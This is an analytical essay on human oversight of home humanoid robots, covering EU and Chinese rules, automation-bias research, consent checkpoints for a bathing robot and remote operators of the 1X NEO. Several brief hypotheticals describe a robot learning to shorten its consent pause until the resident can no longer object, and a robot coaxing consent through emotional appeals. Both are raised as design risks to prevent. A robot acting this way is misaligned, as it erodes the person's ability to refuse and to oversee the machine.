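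Under the EU Machinery Regulation, mobile machinery with an autonomous mode must, where relevant, have a supervisory function. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, attributes this requirement to section 3.2.4 of Annex III. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published* explains that, for farm machines, the machine sends information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The control system must carry out its safety functions itself, even when the supervisor orders an action remotely.

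This rule is not limited to fields and warehouses, so it can apply to a home humanoid that counts as machinery. It also requires that the machine be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This makes sense for a driverless tractor, but in a home it could leave the robot idle when the resident falls on her way to the bathroom at three in the morning.

The supervisor also needs to see the machine and its surroundings, which in a home may require a camera in the bedroom. A manufacturer could argue that the words "where relevant" exempt it from the rule, particularly if the robot moves slowly and reliably detects people, but it would need to support that argument in its risk assessment. The supervisor's powers are narrow. They include stopping the robot from a distance, but using its arms to fold the laundry counts as remote operation rather than supervision.

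### Standards and tests for oversight

A manufacturer would normally follow harmonised standards, which carry a presumption of conformity. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one for the AI Act on logging, transparency and human oversight, but it was not ready in time. When the EU adopted the Omnibus in July 2026, it gave the delay in standards as a main reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems.

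The new law requires the Commission to request, without undue delay, standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the relevant product laws together. Manufacturers of high-risk machinery can rely on standards for the AI Act until machinery has its own standards. In the meantime, the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) explains Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, but following such guidance doesn't give manufacturers a presumption of conformity.

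Whoever finishes the standard will have to decide how a company proves that people can oversee its system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that test whether oversight works. A checklist would record that the humanoid has a stop button and a manual. In an experiment, 40 people over 75 could live with the robot for two weeks while researchers made it bring the wrong box on several days and counted how often anyone noticed.

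The experiment would cost far more, but it would test what matters. The Omnibus offers a possible setting, because Member States may let companies test high-risk AI in machinery under real-world conditions to check it against requirements that include Article 14. The company must first agree on a testing plan with the authorities.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that such tests would produce good results. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies on software that helps officials decide matters such as benefits or bail. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials be able to depart from the machine's advice, and others require meaningful human involvement. Article 14 resembles the last group.

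1. Policymakers allow risky algorithms on the condition that a human oversees them.
2. The condition protects people only if overseers can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. So the condition doesn't provide the protection that justified allowing the algorithm.
5. It does, however, reassure the public and give vendors and agencies someone else to blame.

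In the fifth step of his argument, Green thinks that oversight is harmful as well as useless, because people accept a flawed system when a person oversees it, even though they would have rejected it by itself. He proposes that agencies first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan before the agency adopts it.

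Lack of time makes the problem worse. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) reports Green's comment that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. The resident's daughter has only one robot to check, but she does it while shopping or cooking.

### How often people miss a machine's mistakes

Considerable experimental evidence supports Green's third step, though most of it comes from outside the home. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task in which they had to notice certain events. All of them had the instruments they needed, and some also had an automated aid that usually pointed the events out. The aid made students less watchful. Those who had it noticed only 59% of the events it failed to flag, while those working without it noticed 97%.

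Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

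People defer to home robots too. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues invited 40 people to a house where a robot acted as host. For half of them, the robot made obvious mistakes. It then made odd requests, and most participants complied. About nine in ten threw away unopened letters, and two-thirds poured orange juice into a plant. Those who had seen the robot make mistakes trusted it less but were about as likely to comply. The visit was short, and guests may feel obliged to play along in a researcher's house. A resident might be more willing to refuse if a robot asked her to throw away her own post.

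These findings undermine the earlier calculation about the tablets, in which the daughter's check cut wrong boxes from 2% to 0.5%. That assumed she would catch three mistakes in four. Let $p$ be the robot's error rate, $d$ the share of its errors that she catches, and $f$ the share of its correct choices that she wrongly overrides. The error rate after her check is

$$p(1-d) + (1-p)f$$

Suppose that after months of correct boxes she catches only one error in four and wrongly changes one correct choice in 200. The combined error rate is then $0.02 \times 0.75 + 0.98 \times 0.005$, or 1.99%, almost the same as the robot's 2% without her check. If the robot's error rate falls to 1% and she stays the same, the combined rate is about 1.25%, so her check makes the medicine slightly less safe. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a better robot needs a better overseer, even though its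 success gives her less reason to pay attention.

### Replies to Green

Defenders of Article 14 can point out that it explicitly mentions automation bias and requires oversight to be effective. Providers must also separately manage risks and make the system accurate and robust, and oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain. An official would therefore be misapplying the law by approving a bad robot because it had a stop button.

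This answers part of the criticism, but a rule that overseers should remain aware of a bias doesn't give them a way to resist it. The radiologists presumably knew that computers make mistakes, but that didn't protect them from the bias. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the EU is relying on human oversight without evidence that it works.

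Green studied government algorithms, whose mistakes, such as a wrong risk score, are often invisible to officials. By contrast, anyone in the room can see a robot tipping a full mug over a child, and an untrained person can shout "stop". Oversight should therefore work better for spills and falls than for white tablets, because the wrong tablet can look much like the right one. This advantage is limited, because tea can reach someone's arm before most people have time to speak.

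Oversight also protects the resident's authority. Her power to call off a bath would be worth having even if she judged robots badly. This is the best reply to Green's evidence, which concerns people's skill at detecting faults and does not weaken this reason for oversight.

His argument still holds for safety. A manufacturer shouldn't count a human check as a safeguard until it has measured how well people perform it. If tests show that relatives catch a quarter of the wrong boxes, the manufacturer should use that figure in its risk assessment and add another safeguard, such as a barcode on each box.

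### When the overseer is a frail resident

Article 14 of the AI Act refers to people "to whom human oversight is assigned", but in a private home there may be nobody to assign it. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but its definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The duty therefore doesn't fall on a resident who buys a robot for herself, or on a daughter who buys one for her mother.

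If a home-care agency provides a robot that reads emotions or is a high-risk medical device, the agency is the deployer and must appoint a competent person to oversee it. It is less clear whether this duty applies when the robot is high-risk only as machinery. The Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over parts of the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, including the section with Article 14 but not the deployer's duty to appoint a competent overseer. The law may therefore eventually require that the robot be designed for human oversight without requiring the deployer to appoint anyone competent to oversee it. Employment and health-care rules may fill this gap for an agency, but are unlikely to do so for a family.

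It would be unfair to treat the resident as the safeguard against the robot's mistakes, although she is the person most often in the room and would be entitled to oversee it. She may be asleep, have poor eyesight or be holding on to the robot's arm when it makes a mistake, and even trained radiologists might miss that kind of fault in their own field. Relying on her would also give the manufacturer an easy excuse after an accident.

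The resident's daughter might be better at spotting faults, but she has a job and a child. A professional supervisor could watch at night, but only by looking into the house. The resident may reasonably prefer a somewhat riskier robot to being watched by a stranger on camera, as long as the extra risk falls on her and not on her grandchild.

The resident should decide what happens to her and be able to stop the robot with a word, but she should not have to supervise it. The manufacturer should make the robot safe enough to work when nobody is watching or, if it can't, restrict the robot to simpler tasks. Before starting a task that needs a vigilant human, such as helping her into the bath, the robot should confirm that a capable person is present and willing.

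## China's ethics guidelines and planned mandatory standards

In Europe, Article 14 largely leaves manufacturers to decide where a robot should pause for a human. Two Chinese ministries have recently been more specific. On 30 November 2026, the Ministry of Science and Technology published its *Ethical Guidelines for Intelligent Robot R&D*, under which developers of highly autonomous robots should define the points where a human must confirm. Two days later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory standard that would require humanoids to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. The guidelines are only advisory, and nobody has written the standard yet.

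### From Shanghai to a national plan

China's first governance guidelines for humanoids appeared in Shanghai in July 2024. Five local industry organisations wrote them, including the Shanghai Law Society and a humanoid innovation centre, according to the news site OODA Loop. Under the guidelines, manufacturers should set up risk warnings and emergency response systems, and train users to use the robots ethically and lawfully. Under Article 7, in the text published on NetEase, algorithms should become more transparent so that people can understand a robot's decisions and control them effectively. These aims are reasonable but too broad to settle whether a robot may, for example, open the front door by itself.

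The industry ministry then began to plan detailed standards. It set up a technical committee for humanoids in December 2025, and on 28 February 2026 the committee released a national standards system, CCTV News (2026) reported. The system sorts future standards into six parts: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The requirements themselves go into the individual standards. In August, the ministry opened a consultation on a guide with a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, including a method for grading humanoids' abilities, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026).

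| Document | Date | Who issued it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai guidelines | July 2024 | Five industry organisations | Voluntary, open for signature |
| National standards system | February 2026 | The industry ministry's committee | A plan for which standards to write |
| Ethical guidelines | 30 November 2026 | Science ministry | Guidance for developers |
| Nine mandatory standards | 2 December 2026 | Industry ministry | A proposal to start drafting |

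### What the ethical guidelines ask of developers

A subcommittee of China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee wrote the November guidelines. IT之家, a technology news site, reports that the guidelines define an intelligent robot as one that senses, decides and carries out tasks by itself in unstructured or changing surroundings. A humanoid working in a kitchen with a six-year-old clearly fits this definition.

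The guidelines make a robot's degree of autonomy an important basis for grading risk and for deciding how strong human supervision should be. They also call for risk assessment and design graded by potential harm, as People's Daily (2026) reports. A more autonomous robot isn't always more dangerous. A robot that picks up toys without instructions is highly autonomous and almost harmless, whereas one that lifts a woman out of the bath by a fixed routine has little autonomy and could break her hip. A developer who looked only at autonomy would supervise the toy robot more closely, but the potential for harm is good grounds for giving the bathing robot priority.

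According to the English summary by Global Times, robots must also remain under effective human supervision and authorisation at all times, and people must be able to stop them. Supervising, authorising and stopping a robot are different tasks. The resident in the example household can authorise the robot on Monday to fold laundry every night that week. She can stop it only if she is awake and either it can hear her or she has a button within reach. Supervising it takes the most effort because she has to pay attention.

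Suppose the robot folds laundry at three in the morning while its user sleeps. Li Tao, a researcher at Nankai University, told Science and Technology Daily (2026) that supervision means a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. By that measure, nobody is supervising the robot. A strict developer would either make the robot wait until morning or pay someone to monitor it remotely. A less strict one might accept an alarm loud enough to wake her, which seems fair for laundry but not for anything involving heat or water.

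Developers should also build in ways for people to intervene and take control by pausing, adjusting or terminating what the robot is doing. Adjustment is easy to overlook, but a person being bathed by a robot may want it most often. She may want cooler water or a looser grip without ending the bath, which isn't possible if the robot has only a stop button.

The guidelines are most specific about highly autonomous robots, such as those that keep learning and adapt their behaviour. Developers should give such a robot a dedicated supervision mechanism, define the limits of its authority, and specify the confirmation points. They should also watch how its learning affects supervision. For example, a robot might learn that the resident always agrees to have her back washed and shorten its pause after the question from ten seconds to one. It would still ask, but she would no longer have time to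 object. The developer can prevent this by fixing a minimum pause that the learning software can't change.

Connecting confirmation points to continuous learning leaves a gap, because a bathing robot whose software stays fixed between updates might not count as highly autonomous, even though it touches the resident as much as one that keeps learning. Separate provisions for robots that serve children, older people and people with disabilities would still apply. These require a targeted risk assessment and protective design, but their stated aim is to prevent excessive dependence, emotional manipulation and improper inducement, so a developer could satisfy them without adding a confirmation point before touch.

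A developer should reassess the risks after a major technical update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting, and repeat the ethics review if necessary. Reassessment suits humanoids because they can gain skills by download. A robot that could only run a bath last month may be able to wash hair today, and the resident may not have noticed the update.

### The choices left to developers

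People's Daily describes the guidelines as a reference for research institutions and researchers. The guidelines assume that developers will make many of the decisions that determine how a robot behaves in a bathroom.

| Provision | What the developer still has to choose | In the bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision graded by autonomy and harm | Where one grade ends and the next begins | Whether steadying her elbow needs as much supervision as lifting her |
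| Supervision at all times | Who supervises, and how closely | The resident, her daughter or someone at the company |
| Transfer of control | Who takes over, and how quickly | Whether the robot can hold her safely in the meantime |
| Confirmation points | Which steps need one, whose answer counts and how long to wait | Whether her daughter can agree for her |

The same ministry was more precise about cars. Its 2025 guidelines on driving automation assign responsibility by level, according to the Hong Kong news agency ET Net. Up to level 2, the human driver is usually responsible. At levels 3 and 4, it depends on the situation. At level 5, the driving system is mainly responsible, and that responsibility must be traceable to a person or company. The ministry could do this because the car industry already had an agreed scale. Home robots have several competing scales, and the robot guidelines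 instead make humans ultimately responsible for design, development and deployment.

Guidance can still influence what companies do. Under China's 2023 measures on ethics review, research on human subjects needs an ethics review, and organisations working on AI in ethically sensitive areas should have a review committee. A committee considering a trial of a bathing robot could ask the developer to list the robot's confirmation points and explain each one. That would be a useful check before the robot reaches a home, but it would not stop a care company from changing the settings later.

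### The nine proposed standards

A mandatory standard could bind every manufacturer that sells humanoids in China. In a notice of 2 December, the industry ministry proposed nine such standards, including one on ethical design. According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, the others cover subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive data, recording systems and the management of the machines.

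The ministry invited comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start drafting the standards, and it allowed 18 months for each one, according to N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026). If work began straight after the consultation, the drafts would be due around June 2028. Many more humanoids will be in use by then. China produced over 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and an official expected more than 100,000 for the whole year, according to Global Times (2026).

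According to Xinhua, the ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep indicating that it is a robot while it is switched on. It would also have to limit excessive emotional companionship, let the user turn off its emotional mode with one touch, and not induce emotional dependence. In private settings, it would have to protect privacy automatically. The user would have to actively confirm intimate physical contact.

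The one-touch exit is a good rule because it keeps the robot from trying to change the user's mind, for example by asking "Are you sure? I'll miss you." The November guidelines similarly require developers of companion robots to assess how hard it is for users to leave, provide a way to end the relationship, and not try to increase attachment or time spent with the robot. But "emotional mode" still needs a definition. If the resident turns it off, the robot should stop telling her that it enjoys her company, but it should still speak calmly when she slips.

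The standard also needs to say who may press the button that turns off the emotional mode. The resident should be able to do so whenever she likes. Her daughter's dislike of hearing the robot flatter her mother doesn't entitle her to take away a companion that her mother enjoys. If the standard gives this power to "the user" without defining the term, the person with the password may get it.

"Intimate" is just as unclear. The word might refer mainly to sexual contact, which some companies already try to prevent. Sun Niannian, founder of the Chinese manufacturer HokMind, said her company left flexible sensors out of its robots' skin so that people wouldn't use the robots specifically to satisfy men's needs, according to the Russian news site 72news. But Xinhua mentions home care and elder care among the settings the standard addresses, and washing a naked person is intimate in any ordinary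 sense. The drafters should define the term by body part and type of contact, because the robot's purpose matters less to the person it is touching.

### Confirmation points for a bathing robot

The table shows one way to apply the proposed rule when the robot helps the resident with her bath. The steps and answers are illustrative and do not come from either ministry. They assume that a capable adult is in the house and that the robot has passed safety tests for lifting people.

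| Before the robot | It needs the resident to | If she doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the water | Say that she wants a bath now | It leaves the tub empty and may ask once more later |
| Helps her undress | Agree, then hold out her sleeve | It leaves her clothes alone |
| Lifts her over the rim | Agree and take hold of its arm | It leaves her on the stool beside the tub |
| Washes her | Agree to each area of the body | It offers her the sponge |
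| Lets a remote operator see her | Agree to that person watching | It keeps the camera feed off and calls her daughter |
| Lifts her out | Say that she is ready | It checks whether she is conscious and gets help if she isn't |

"Active confirmation" means that silence doesn't count as consent, and a box that a user's daughter ticked when setting up the robot shouldn't count either. The person the robot touches has to confirm for herself, and she has to know what she is agreeing to. If she says yes to a bath, for example, she hasn't yet agreed to let a machine wash between her legs.

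Her agreement also means little if the robot coaxed her into it. If she has grown fond of the robot and it says that a bath would make it happy, she may agree to please it. The simplest protection is for the robot to leave its emotional mode whenever it asks permission to touch her, and to ask in the same neutral words each time.

The robot can also misunderstand her. Suppose she has three baths a week with six confirmation points each, which makes 936 questions a year. If she refuses 5% of the time and the robot mistakes 2% of her refusals for agreement, the number of times it goes ahead against her wishes is

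$$936 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 \approx 0.94$$

or about once a year. Now suppose the robot also needs a gesture, such as a hand on its arm, and wrongly detects that gesture in 10% of her refusals. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, it would go ahead against her wishes about once in 11 years. They may not be independent, because a woman who reaches out to push the robot away can look like one who is taking its arm. The robot therefore also has to respond when she says "stop" after it has begun.

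How the robot should respond to "stop" depends on what it is doing. If it is washing her, it can take its hand away. If it is holding her above the rim, letting go would injure her, so it should lower her to the nearest seat and then let go. It should explain this before it lifts her, because this is part of what she is agreeing to.

Asking once for the whole bath would cover too much, but asking before every touch would be far too often. If washing her takes 40 strokes of the sponge and each question takes five seconds, she would spend over three minutes answering questions while the water cooled. She would also soon say yes without listening. Asking once for each of five areas of the body would take 25 seconds.

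A workable rule is for the robot to ask again when something changes that she might reasonably mind, such as the area of the body, the kind of contact or who is watching. Between questions, it can tell her what it is about to do and carry on unless she objects. She is then in the loop at the start of each step, because the robot needs her consent, and on the loop during the step, because she can object.

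The resident might prefer to give permission in advance. One general permission is probably enough for a hand under her elbow, provided she can withdraw it at any time. Washing is different because she may be willing one day and not the next. Law researchers Li Zhi and Chen Yingying (2025) propose "dynamic" authorisation for personal data that robots collect, because the usual ways of controlling personal information work badly with machines that constantly sense their surroundings. The idea also suits touch. The resident could let the robot skip an explanation she has heard many times, but still have it ask whether she wants her back washed that day.

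If the resident can't answer when the robot asks to begin a bath, it should not start, because skipping a bath seldom harms anyone by the next morning. But if she loses consciousness in the water, the robot should hold her head above the surface, open the drain, and call the emergency services and the adult in the house without waiting for confirmation. A standard that required confirmation before all intimate contact, with no exception for emergencies, would prohibit this rescue. The resident should hear about the exception before her first bath, so that she can refuse the robot's help with bathing if she finds the exception unacceptable.

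A woman who can understand questions but has lost her speech after a stroke could squeeze a soft ball once for yes and twice for no, and a carer could check with her beforehand that the signals work. If she has also lost the capacity to decide about bathing, someone with legal authority may be able to agree on her behalf. Even then, the robot should stop washing her if she pushes its hand away, because her distress still matters.

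### Supporters and critics

Gong Ke, who sits on the subcommittee that drafted the ethical guidelines, defended them to Science and Technology Daily by arguing that people may be able to roll back a software error, whereas a robot's misjudgement can become an irreversible physical act. He has a stake in the guidelines, but his argument is sound, and it supports putting confirmation points before irreversible steps rather than spreading them evenly through a task.

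Well before the guidelines appeared, Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, argued in the Shanghai news magazine 新民周刊 (2025) that humanoids should have more freedom. He supports some rigid limits on how they interact with people but wants to leave them room to evolve through unsupervised learning. He also opposes treating them purely as tools and would regard them as a "potential other". His view would conflict with the guidelines if learning took a robot beyond what people can supervise. The two are easier to reconcile in the bathroom, where the robot could learn by itself how firmly she likes her back scrubbed but should not be able to learn to stop asking first.

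The law firm Han Kun (2026) warns that permission limits and human control can fail because of third-party interfaces, model updates, the way a dealer installs the robot or the customer's own settings. It advises companies to establish who chooses the model, sets the robot's permissions, can update or stop it remotely, and holds the evidence of what it did. For example, a care home that is short of staff might turn off the confirmation points to save ten minutes per bath. Residents would then lose their say, even though the robot worked correctly when it left the factory. A mandatory standard could prevent this by requiring that the most important confirmation points be locked and that any change to the others be recorded.

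Manufacturers will help to write that standard. N1 names UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot among the main drafters, alongside the China Electronics Standardization Institute and Peking University. The manufacturers' involvement is useful because they know what their robots can detect and which rules would be impossible to follow, but they also have to bear the cost of complying. UBTECH, for example, has an obvious interest in how the standard defines "excessive" companionship, because one of its brands launched a lifelike humanoid in June 2026.

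The drafters named in N1 include no organisation of care workers or older people, though both would be useful on the question of bathing. An engineer can measure how long a question takes, but someone who has bathed hundreds of frail people knows whether a question will reassure or frighten them.

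## Remote operators of home robots: the 1X NEO

A bathing robot that calls a remote operator lets a stranger see into the bathroom. Remote help with ordinary housework raises the same problem in a milder form. 1X, an American firm with Norwegian roots, sells a humanoid called NEO that works alone on chores it knows and lets a company employee guide it through the rest. NEO is 168 cm tall and has a soft body in a knitted suit. At 30 kg it is much lighter than Neura's 80 kg humanoid, so it should do less damage if it falls on someone.

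### What NEO does alone and when an operator takes over

In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that from its first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. For other chores, a 1X employee, whom the company calls an "Expert", guides the robot. NEO is meant to learn from each session so that it needs less help next time.

1X's product page for NEO uses "Get the door" as its example of autonomy and "Laundry" as its example of a job for an Expert. These examples make sense if tasks are divided only by what the robot can manage, since a door is easier than a fitted sheet. They don't account for the resident's permission, which the robot needs to let someone in but not to fold a sheet.

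The owner must confirm twice before an Expert, a 1X employee in the United States, takes over the robot, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on NEO's status in November 2026. She first books the session, then lets the Expert in by voice or on her phone. The Expert sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and steers it with a virtual-reality headset. Light rings where the ears would be change colour while the Expert is connected.

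1X also promises to blur people in the operator's view and to let owners mark rooms as off-limits. The robot itself stays out of those rooms, so it can't clean an off-limits bathroom or go to the owner if she falls there. A better design would have separate settings for where the robot may go and where an operator may look.

Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, said in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. SMARTmania reports that cooking is also blocked at first. The ban on hot things keeps NEO away from a pan of boiling water, but it is harder to apply to a mug of tea, because the robot has to work out whether the mug is hot. The ban should cover operators too, since a person in a headset can't feel the heat.

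The owner can also steer NEO from anywhere, using a phone and a headset. In the example household, the daughter would probably do this. Her mother may trust her more than a stranger but still not want her looking around the bedroom. Family members should therefore also need the resident's approval, and a voice command from the six-year-old shouldn't be enough to give anyone remote access.

### From the launch to late 2026

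In October 2025, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO at 1X's headquarters. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes a passage in which the robot took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher. DroneXL (2025) reports that it also took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to load a few dishes. A person in a headset controlled the robot during all of these tasks. 1X did share a video of NEO opening a door on its own, according to an article reproduced on kompas.wasmer.app.

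The test gave little reason for confidence in NEO's autonomy, but it also showed the limits of remote operation. Even with a person in control, the robot nearly fell and was slow at its chores. Some of the difficulty must lie in the body, the controls or the connection, and a smarter robot or a more alert operator won't remove all of it.

Børnich expected NEO to do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. In January 2026, 1X presented a new model that generates a short video of how a task should look and turns it into movements. SMARTmania reports that the model needs 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement. If the robot has to wait for each plan, it would spend nearly five minutes waiting for every two minutes of movement.

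1X opened a factory in California in April 2026 and gave the first robots to its employees to try at home. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, with deliveries to homes promised before the end of the year. There was therefore still no independent evidence from customers' homes a year after the launch.

Neither 1X's launch announcement nor its product page gives a percentage for how much of its work NEO does alone, so any such figure should be considered unverified. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that a task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for the robot, but gives no source for that limit. Buyers can't rely on the advertising either, because 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describe the published specifications and performance data as a general illustration,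 with no warranty that the robot will match them. A more useful figure would be the number of times an operator has to step in per hour of housework, with a list of the chores.

### One handover, step by step

1X describes sessions that the owner books in advance. Booking ahead suits a chore the robot has never done, but a robot can also get stuck halfway through one it knows. Suppose NEO is emptying the washing machine and a sheet catches on the rim of the drum while the resident is standing nearby with her walking frame. The table shows how a handover might go, with a fallback for each step.

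| Step | What should happen | How it can fail | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot detects a problem | It notices that the sheet hasn't moved after two pulls | It mistakes stretching cloth for progress and pulls harder | A limit on force makes it let go |
| It requests help | It asks the resident whether an operator may look | She has dozed off, or no operator is free | It leaves the washing and moves away |
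| The operator gains a picture of the room | He looks at the machine, the floor and the people | He misses that she has taken hold of the sheet | The robot warns him that someone is within reach |
| Control passes | He confirms that he has control, and the ear rings change colour | The arm jumps to match the position of his hand | The arm stays still until the positions match |
| The operator works | He frees the sheet with small movements | The picture lags or the connection drops | The robot stops pulling and keeps its balance |
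| Control returns | The robot looks at the room again and says what it will do next | It resumes its old plan and trips over a basket he has moved | It waits until it has checked the floor |

The danger that the operator misses this detail is serious because NEO's privacy blurring could hide it. The Robot Report writes that NEO blurs people's faces, whereas SMARTmania writes only that it blurs people. The operator can still see the resident's hand on the sheet if the software blurs only faces, but he may not if it blurs her whole body. The robot could blur her skin and clothes but draw a sharp outline around her, so that he knows where she is without seeing what she looks like.

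Two companies have already faced embarrassment after their humanoids fell, apparently because of a lost connection. SlashGear mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected. At a trade show in Taiwan in June 2026, Neura's humanoid walked on stage carrying a tray and soon fell backwards. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, the chip company Qualcomm blamed a communication failure that had triggered the robot's safe-fall mode, which made it fall.

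If the robot loses its connection to the operator, it should be able to stay upright without the network, since it can still sense the floor and move its own legs. It should loosen its grip if somebody else is holding the same object. It should then wait a few seconds for the connection to return. If it doesn't, the robot can sit down and tell the resident that the operator has gone.

### How quickly a person can take over

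Most experiments on how people take over from automated systems involve driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people ride at 70 mph in a simulated car that steered itself. When the car prompted them to take over in non-emergency conditions, they needed about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds without another task and 6.1 seconds with one.

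A driver can be holding the wheel without knowing what is happening. Situation awareness means noticing what is around you, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then had them place the cars on a plan of the road. The accuracy of their placements improved little after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

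An operator looking into a kitchen might likewise locate the table and the washing machine before he realises that the child is running towards them. A kitchen is calmer than a motorway, which should help him, but drivers know what a road looks like, and he may never have seen this kitchen. In Yanco and Drury's *"Where Am I?"* (2004), people steering robots through a search-and-rescue test course spent about 30% of their time just finding out where the robot was and what surrounded it.

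Delay makes the work harder even after the operator understands the room. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, MacKenzie and Ware (1993) delayed the cursor while people pointed at targets on a screen. With a delay of 225 milliseconds, people took 64% longer and made about three times as many errors as they did with almost no delay. A robot's hand moving at half a metre per second travels 11 cm during that delay. An operator can compensate by moving the hand a little and then waiting to see the result, which may partly explain why remote housework is so slow.

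These numbers come from tests on screens and in simulators, so they can't predict how long a NEO operator would need. They do suggest that remote help is better suited to freeing a stuck sheet than to helping a resident who is losing her balance.

### How many robots one operator can look after

An operator who is steering NEO's hands can't do anything else. If the robot works alone for long stretches, however, he might help several households in turn. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, estimate how many robots one person can keep busy by dividing the length of a full cycle by the part that needs a human. If a robot works alone for $A$ minutes and then needs help for $B$ minutes, the number is

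$$N = \frac{A + B}{B}$$

If a robot works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, $N$ is 5. But this assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. In a standard queueing model with random work and help times, an operator shared by five robots would already be busy about 69% of the times a robot needed help, compared with 20% for an operator shared by two.

If a company boasts of five robots per operator, its robots may spend most of their time waiting for help. 1X can avoid a queue for booked sessions by spreading them through the day, but unexpected problems, which can be urgent, may have to wait for an operator.

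In *Scaling Effects in Multi-robot Control* (2008), Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues had people control 4, 8 or 12 simulated search-and-rescue robots. Performance improved from 4 robots to 8 but fell at 12, while workload kept rising. In *Field Trial for Simultaneous Teleoperation of Mobile Social Robots* (2009), Glas, Kanda and colleagues built a system that let one person run four robots that moved around and talked to people. Neither study involved handling objects next to a frail person, so the safe number of robots per operator is probably lower in homes, and an operator should run only one robot while it is touching someone.

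Staffing also gives 1X a business reason to keep Expert sessions short. Its factory can initially build 10,000 robots a year. If each robot needed an hour of Expert time per week, and each Expert could spend 35 hours a week in a headset, the company would need about 286 Experts. Under the planned $499 monthly subscription, an operator who cost $20 an hour would use up a month's fee in about 25 hours. The workloads and wages in these examples are invented.

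An opinion piece in The Robot Report recommends accepting this drawback and selling NEO mainly as a body for remote workers, as a more practical option than waiting for full autonomy. Selling it this way would also make the operators' working conditions part of the product. Ynet News' *NEO* raises the question of their wages and notes that their work trains the machines that may replace them. The length of their shifts also matters to the resident, because an operator in his seventh hour in a headset is a poor safeguard, however carefully she approved the session.

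### The privacy cost of asking for help

In the earlier formula for when a robot should ask, the drawbacks of asking were delay and annoyance. Asking a remote operator also reduces privacy, and much of that loss can fall on people who never wanted the help. The robot should therefore try the least intrusive question first. It can ask the resident whether the sheet is caught. If that doesn't work, it could send the operator one cropped picture of the drum, and open a live view only if the picture isn't enough.

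SMARTmania points out that even when faces are blurred, an operator can still see the dishes in the sink and the letters on the table. Blurring also doesn't mask voices, which NEO can pick up with its four microphones. A resident who is used to the robot may forget that an operator could overhear her talking to her daughter about money.

At the launch, Børnich presented data sharing as part of the deal, telling Stern, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better". By November 2026, according to SMARTmania, 1X was promising that NEO works without data sharing and that owners can forbid 1X from using their data to improve it. Refusing to let 1X train on a recording is different from refusing to let an Expert watch, so owners need to be able to make the two choices separately. Even when NEO works alone, it sometimes sends sensor data to the company's servers, which are not supposed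 to store it.

Owners who give permission at the start also have little control over what people do with the pictures later. SMARTmania reports that test versions of Roomba robot vacuums photographed homes in 2020 to train image recognition, which the testers had agreed to. Gig workers in Venezuela who labelled the pictures then shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. The companies correctly called this a breach of contract, but the pictures had already been shared.

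**Guests.** The resident can agree to a session in her own home, but she can't agree on behalf of a visitor. The ear rings are a good signal for people who know what the colours mean, but a plumber who arrives halfway through the session won't know. NEO should tell him aloud that a person is watching through its cameras, and pause the session until he has had a chance to object or move to another room. This will sometimes spoil the session, but that is fair because the plumber doesn't benefit from the housework.

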